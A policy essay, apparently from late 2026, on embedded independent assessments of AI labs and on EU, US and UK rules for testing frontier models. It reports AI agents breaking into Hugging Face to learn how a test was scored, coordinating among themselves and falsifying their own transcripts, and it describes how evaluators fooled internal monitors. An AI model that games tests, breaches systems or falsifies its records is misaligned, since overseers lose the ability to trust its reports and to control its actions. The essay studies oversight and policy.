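An evaluator who tests a model through a programming interface sees how it responds to her tasks, but not what the developer's staff use it for, which passwords and servers it can access, or whether anyone reads the alarms it sets off. In the hacking case, she could confirm that the checkpoint takes over 9 of 20 simulated networks, but she could not discover that staff allow coding agents based on the same model to edit the program that monitors those agents.

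Embedded assessments put independent evaluators inside the company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say these evaluators need "employee-like access", which means about the same access to systems, staff and unpublished information as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This doesn't mean access to everything, which few employees have.

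A developer could instead build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. However, outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and the copy would go out of date whenever staff changed a tool or a permission. Working on site can also be more secure, because the developer does not have to give an organisation whose security may be weak remote access to a sensitive model.

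### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer his questions.

Rein found several new weaknesses. Some agent activity escaped monitoring, and he could reliably trick the monitors. Anthropic fixed one fault within a day, but Rein suspected that the system still had at least 5 to 20 basic flaws. He concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

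Exploiting these weaknesses often required knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so Rein also tested how well the agents could plan an attack. He gave them 32 ideas for getting round the company's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got 19 right (59%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. A human researcher who answered 12 of the questions scored about 90%. These results are reassuring about the models of early 2026, but Rein noted that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents' lack of knowledge of the company's systems, and training a model on the company's own code might give it far more of that knowledge.

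An evaluator with access only to an external interface could hardly have learned any of this. But Rein was one person examining part of one system, and his published findings do not cover whether staff respond properly to alarms. Few people could check his work, because METR gave the full 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to only some of its own staff.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second case was an investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' chains of thought.

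They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers. Server logs alone could hardly have revealed this motive. The agents were also well organised. One of them handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group.

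The investigators planned to spend only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back to clarify how it had put the data together, and then a third time to give them a fuller set of transcripts. On the third visit, they learned that a word they had taken for a stage in the agents' project was an agent's name. If they had received only a single fixed package of documents, they might have published the mistake.

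Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators still could not query the model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would behave the same way in a similar situation. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which mattered because some agents had learned to falsify their own records, making a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, and roughly 10% of the agents' activity was missing. Independent server records might have helped with both problems.

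The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The conclusions about what the agents under investigation did are fairly strong. However, the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

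METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

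### How to design an assessment

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its assessors should settle in advance. The first is scope. They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. The restrictions matter because they have to contain an agent when monitoring fails. Later assessments could cover the security of the model weights, or whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

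The second choice is how assessors gather information. They can test live systems, read documents such as incident reports, and talk to staff. Each source helps to check the others. For example, assessors might read in a document that reviewers read every serious alarm within an hour, but then find a two-day backlog in the alarm log and learn from an engineer that a filter deletes some alarms before anyone sees them. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to give assessors whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them.

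Duration and timing are the next two choices. An assessment can last for a fixed period, for as long as the work requires, or indefinitely. Assessors can come when the developer invites them, at regular intervals, after an incident, or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents, because internal systems change often. If a faulty update disabled a monitor for two weeks, a single three-week visit at a random time of year would have about a 10% chance of overlapping with the fault. Four evenly spaced visits of the same length would raise this to about 38%, while a permanent team would be present throughout the fault.

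The fifth choice covers contract terms, including access rights, security rules, the assessors' independence and their legal protection. The sixth is disclosure, which can range from complete secrecy to a detailed public report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The developer could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The assessors would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

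The last choice is who hears about a serious problem. Charnock and colleagues would make one senior employee responsible for the company's response. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, particularly serious cases would also go to a government body. The developer would also publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts. Such a plan is important because the pilots showed that assessors can find faults quickly, but outsiders have little evidence that the repairs worked.

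### From pledges to contracts

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access too.

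CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that when Anthropic published an update on 15 October, six METR employees had received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

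Only METR has this level of access, the highest of three. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations. METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run and retest the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

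| Question | Recommended | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Equal to staff who do similar work | Roughly equal to risk assessment staff, with three exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
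| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, covering only released models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Openness about redactions | Assessors state whether they matter | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain their effect | Transluce may say whether they affected its conclusions |

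Anthropic's terms come close to the recommendations but exclude model architecture. That could matter because a new architecture might let a model reason in ways that monitors cannot read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. If METR's embedded team reports quarterly, its first report would be due by mid-January 2027.

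OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to that of an employee, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. But METR will be able to test checkpoints from the run it is examining, whereas the investigators in August could not query the model. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings.

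The limits on talking to staff are more troubling. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees could therefore hesitate to report problems that their managers would rather hide. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

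Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Assessors can still use what staff tell them as a lead, but they need enough access to find the evidence elsewhere. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

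### Confidentiality

Companies worry that assessors will carry their secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, supervised workspaces, checks on material leaving the building, and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, an assessor may pose less risk than an employee who can move to a rival at any time. The existing pilots partly support this approach, because the researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring used devices that never left its premises.

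A harder problem is that the most secret information is often the best evidence about risk. METR faced this problem in an 11-week study, separate from the embedded programme, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

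That argument is reasonable, but it means readers must trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A second group of assessors could help by examining the unredacted evidence and reporting publicly whether they reached the same conclusion.

### Lawsuits

Assessors' notes could also become evidence against the company. Charnock and colleagues cite a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. The risk is real for OpenAI, which California has sued over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged losses of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

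Charnock and colleagues sensibly propose that assessors warn the company about any legal demand for their records, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. That goes too far, because a company could then cancel an assessment if it expected unfavorable findings. At the least, the assessors should be free to announce that the company withdrew and when.

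### Staff time

Hosting assessors takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, although standard contracts and a dedicated contact person can reduce the work. The shortage of assessors is a bigger constraint. A team of six would have been between 12% and 29% of METR's staff in January 2026. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. A small team can still do useful work if it chooses a few important systems and reports clearly what it left out.

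### Closeness to the host

Assessors who spend months with a company's staff, and want to be invited back, may become reluctant to criticise it. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that the need for good relations with companies, and the fear of discouraging future invitations, affected judgement calls while they drafted and redacted their report. They had spent only six days on site, and a permanent team could face stronger pressure.

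Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Banking and nuclear inspection offer partial remedies. Krell notes that large banks have resident examiners who rotate. US law also bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work from a bank for a year after they stop supervising it. AI assessors could adopt both rules. Some of OpenAI's restrictions have precedents in nuclear inspection. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency need the approval of the country they inspect, and its representatives may accompany them. They can visit only agreed points in declared nuclear facilities. A host's right to approve assessors is therefore compatible with serious inspection, provided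 the host cannot keep rejecting people until it finds friendly ones.

The comparison with banking is weakest on who chooses the inspectors, since regulators place examiners in banks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own assessors. Anthropic, which made the comparison itself, admits that it is imperfect. Its arrangement with METR also separates the assessment team from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but leaves fewer people who could notice if the team had become too sympathetic to Anthropic.

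METR has nevertheless disagreed with a host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact details but had to let the disagreement appear.

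## What do laws and governments require?

METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A law can instead compel a developer to test its models, report the results and give officials access. The European Union and several American states have passed such laws, but these laws mostly let developers choose the tests and thresholds. None of the regimes below explicitly gives officials legal power to stop a training run.

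| Regime | Who is covered | Evaluations and timing | Who sees the results | Power to stop training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | During development and before release | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | As the developer's own framework promises, with a report at release | The public and a state emergency office | None, only penalties |
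| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same | The public and a new state office | None, only penalties |
| US federal government | Companies that agree to take part | Voluntary tests, often before release | The government and the developer | None in statute, but informal pressure |
| United Kingdom | Companies that agree to take part | Voluntary tests, often before release | AISI and the developer, with some published findings | None |

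### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. These duties took effect in August 2025.

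The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way. Signatories run lighter tests at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release. They also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Their security must at least withstand insiders and attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3.

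The Code also allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the signatory judges the systemic risk acceptable. In the hacking case, if the company's framework treats 5 out of 20 as the limit of acceptable risk, a score of 9 would oblige the company to add protections or stop. The company chooses that limit itself. The AI Office receives the framework and normally gets a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale. Officials could therefore learn of the score months after the training team did.

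The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the company's documents are insufficient or there are signs of a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to the source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

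The Commission can also restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the market, but this does little about models that nobody sells, such as the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took a more cooperative approach, saying she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's summary of the month.

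To use its powers well, the AI Office needs people who can tell a good hacking test from a bad one. An essay on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, raises the concern that the Office recruits too slowly and conventionally to get them. It contrasts the Office with the UK's AISI, which pays technical staff far more than is usual in government and has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

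### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds, use outside evaluators, secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use.

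When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This gives officials some information about models the public has not yet seen, but the information comes from the developer.

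If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue. The legal finding and the publicity would probably worry the company more than the money. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

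New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

Two more California bills deal with who may do such checks. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. Both had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The bills address a weakness in audit requirements, which achieve little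 if a company can hire any auditor it likes.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend within two months how to strengthen California's AI safety laws. Fladgate reports that the order also aims to speed up independent oversight and the creation of an off switch for frontier models that go out of control.

### Auditing a company against its own rules

An audit of the kind Illinois requires can establish whether a company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate. If the developer in the hacking case had raised its threshold from 5 to 10 and published its reasons a month before the run, an auditor could point out the change, but a score of 9 would still be compliant under a law that required only that the company follow its current framework.

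An annual audit is also too slow to block decisions before the company acts on them. If a company makes its decisions evenly through the year and the auditor examines them all at the end, the decisions are six months old on average. By then the company may have released the model and used it to build the next one. The audit can still make the company more careful, because staff know that somebody will eventually read the records.

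Legal penalties for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. A company that promises "appropriate measures" at 5 successes takes less legal risk than one that promises to stop. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers can also submit one document for the law and use another for their real decisions. He points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The two may agree in substance, but an auditor should check both, and a legislature could help by setting minimum thresholds that every framework must contain.

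### The US federal government

Compliance with federal requirements is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Amodei, it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it is useful mainly as a public promise that outsiders can use to judge the companies.

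The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. CAISSI tests models and safeguards by agreement with developers, sometimes together with the UK's AISI. AISI's *We are now the AI Security Institute* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this work, so voluntary testing can involve deep access.

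The two institutes do not need permission to test a model whose weights are public, but by then it is too late to prevent the model's release. In July, they jointly assessed the open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models, according to UK AISI.

CAISSI also helped write the first federal guidance on incidents during training and testing, published on 16 October with the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes its ten voluntary practices. The guidance advises developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment. It says work should start or resume only when the company's own leaders are satisfied with the risk.

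The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. This excludes attacks that an outsider tricks the agent into. The guidance also covers near misses, which matter because OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that developers should confirm containment before agents resume work, and should notify the government.

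The government may have more power in practice than any statute gives it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a think tank, writes in its proposal for federal law that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers cannot know in advance which test a model must pass, and auditors cannot check whether the government treated two companies alike. A published threshold would be better, even when officials are right to hold a model back.

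### Testing in the United Kingdom

According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI has tested frontier models for three years and found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. It has no legal power to make a company share a model.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first submitting it to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

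Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

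Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the government to put AISI on a statutory footing. That could help with models sold in Britain, because the government could make testing a condition of sale. It would help less with a model that an American company uses only internally or shares with a few American partners. A statute would also leave open what happens if the US government tells the company to wait, so Britain would still need an agreement with the United States.

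The UK is planning one binding change. Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Many details are still undecided, including which organisations would have to report.

AISI is trying to influence testing practice without imposing requirements, so developers can ignore its advice for now. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's speech, argues that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now appear during development. AISI wants to work out better practices and controls with developers and other governments, and the results could later inform formal technical standards.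 Working out the practices first is sensible, because a legislature that fixes a testing method before anyone knows whether it works may be stuck with a bad one.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access to models. It could instead help British testing firms meet high standards, which the country's accreditation service could then certify, and lead research on verifying what AI developers do. Both would be useful, but neither would show the government what a new model can do before its release.

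### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws, then decided they were not enough. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and an accompanying company framework called for outside testing and a government agency with power to block or withdraw dangerous models. Amodei compared this with the inspection of aircraft before they enter service. In November he extended the proposal to five principles. The table lists each principle with the closest existing rule.

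| Principle | What the law would require | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | The EU Code's assessments during development |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license | The Commission's power to evaluate a model |
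| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access to check safety practices and risk controls | None, only voluntary agreements |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones | None, only Anthropic's 14-day experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further | The EU Code's acceptable-risk condition, which each company defines |

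Amodei would let the government block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined administrative process. This would be the largest change from existing law. In the hacking case, an agency could order the run to stop at 9 successes even if the company's chair wanted to continue. It would need to learn the score in time, which is why the rules on early assessments and embedded evaluators matter.

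The June framework limits these duties to a few companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Spending counts because a company with no product could still train a dangerous model. The framework would require a risk report at least every six months and at least one independent evaluator. The regulator would review the thresholds every year because computing power is only a rough guide to danger and later models may be dangerous with less of it.

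Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies that comply with the rules to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but doubts that risk reports or audits would constrain a company that wanted to game them. He asks Anthropic to explain what consequences a bad result would have.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the proposals but questions whether Anthropic will back them. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. He says Anthropic appears to regard its support for the draft as a mistake,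 but he does not find that explanation plausible. The draft clearly conflicts with the essay, and Anthropic could resolve the conflict by publicly supporting a bill that contains the five principles.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI also wants binding federal law. In his September statement, Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. The rules would apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. It also wants developers to notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during training or testing, a requirement that would have covered Hugging Face.

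The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's policy blueprint, finds that the blueprint would require a federal evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the release. The developer could also go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's capacity to test.

If the agency could finish 12 evaluations a year within the deadline and developers submitted 20 models, eight would go on sale without a completed test, even though the law calls the test mandatory. The burden of proof would be on the government, and developers would benefit whenever the agency was short of staff. A better rule would extend the deadline when the first results are worrying or when the developer has been slow to provide access.

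The Institute also questions OpenAI's plan to build a new market of private assessors. It argues that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. This argument is persuasive for the tests themselves, which need secret information and a few rare specialists. Less specialised staff can audit a company's records, so private firms could do much of that work under government rules.

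### The industry's Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to regulate themselves. They hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing before release and for incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

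The companies are modeling their planned AI body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers to belong. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA's rules. The AI body would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are still undefined. If a company could leave after failing a test and keep selling its models, the body would lack the legal power that makes FINRA effective.

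A voluntary body could still get competing developers to report tests in the same format, so that outsiders could compare them. It could also write standards that a later law makes compulsory. Lehane says industry standards would add to federal rules, not replace them. That will be easier to believe if the companies keep supporting legislation after their own authority opens.

### Large firms and competition law

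Rules written with the help of the largest developers may protect those developers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams will write the rules and shut out everyone else. Lehane replies that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier companies currently set their own rules.

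The proposed size limits partly address the objection. A new company with modest revenue and spending would have no duties under Anthropic's framework. Once its AI revenue passed $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of that revenue. Delays could hurt more than fees, since a 90-day wait does more harm to a company with only one product. The greater danger is in the content of the rules, because established companies could favour a test that suits their own systems or a security standard that only owners of huge data centres can meet. Regulators should therefore take evidence from smaller developers and independent researchers.

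Voluntary pacts can also run into competition law, because an agreement among competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that doing both could look like "moat digging".

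Sharing a method for detecting escapes should be easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing on a common release date, because sharing a method does not restrict anyone's output. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide for developers. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

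### Who checks the regulator?

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei, despite discussing AI alignment at length, doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch AI off. A government with this power could punish a company for political reasons or exempt a favoured one. The reports of unexplained federal delays give this concern some support. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly want to avoid a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

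Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland (2026) thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested decisions (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, AI Futures Project). He would still give the government the power to block models, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks to the public against their own benefits.

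Lifland is probably right that some judgement is unavoidable, but the law can make that judgement easier to challenge. It could require the agency to publish its thresholds in advance, give written reasons for any order blocking a model, and review the order within a fixed time. A court could hear appeals, and the judge could see confidential evidence. The agency would also need the power to act immediately in an emergency, because if an appeal suspended the order, a dangerous training run could finish before the hearing.

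### Would the proposals slow AI enough?

The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's first three principles but thinks the package falls far short. Lifland's modelling suggests that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company maintained it throughout. Its six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues.

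The forecast behind these numbers is very uncertain, so the exact delays deserve little weight. The comparison between measures is more useful because it shows that a delay in starting one run doesn't reliably indicate how much a company has slowed down. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, also considers the waiting periods too short. He told the news site TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

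Lifland's colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield object to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so official approval could give companies unearned credit for safety. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. A cap does not depend on a model's test results, so a model cannot get around it by recognising the test.

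But a cap would need its own evidence. Inspectors would have to know about all of a company's chips and how the company was using them, which is close to the monitoring that Brundage and colleagues reserve for their higher assurance levels. If safety research were exempt, someone would also have to separate it from capability research. The two approaches are compatible, because a cap could limit the overall pace while evaluations continued to determine which models need stronger protection.

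Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States does not have that long a lead over China, he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He does not explain in detail why a shorter slowdown would be enough to make the risk very small, as Lifland and Mowshowitz complain.

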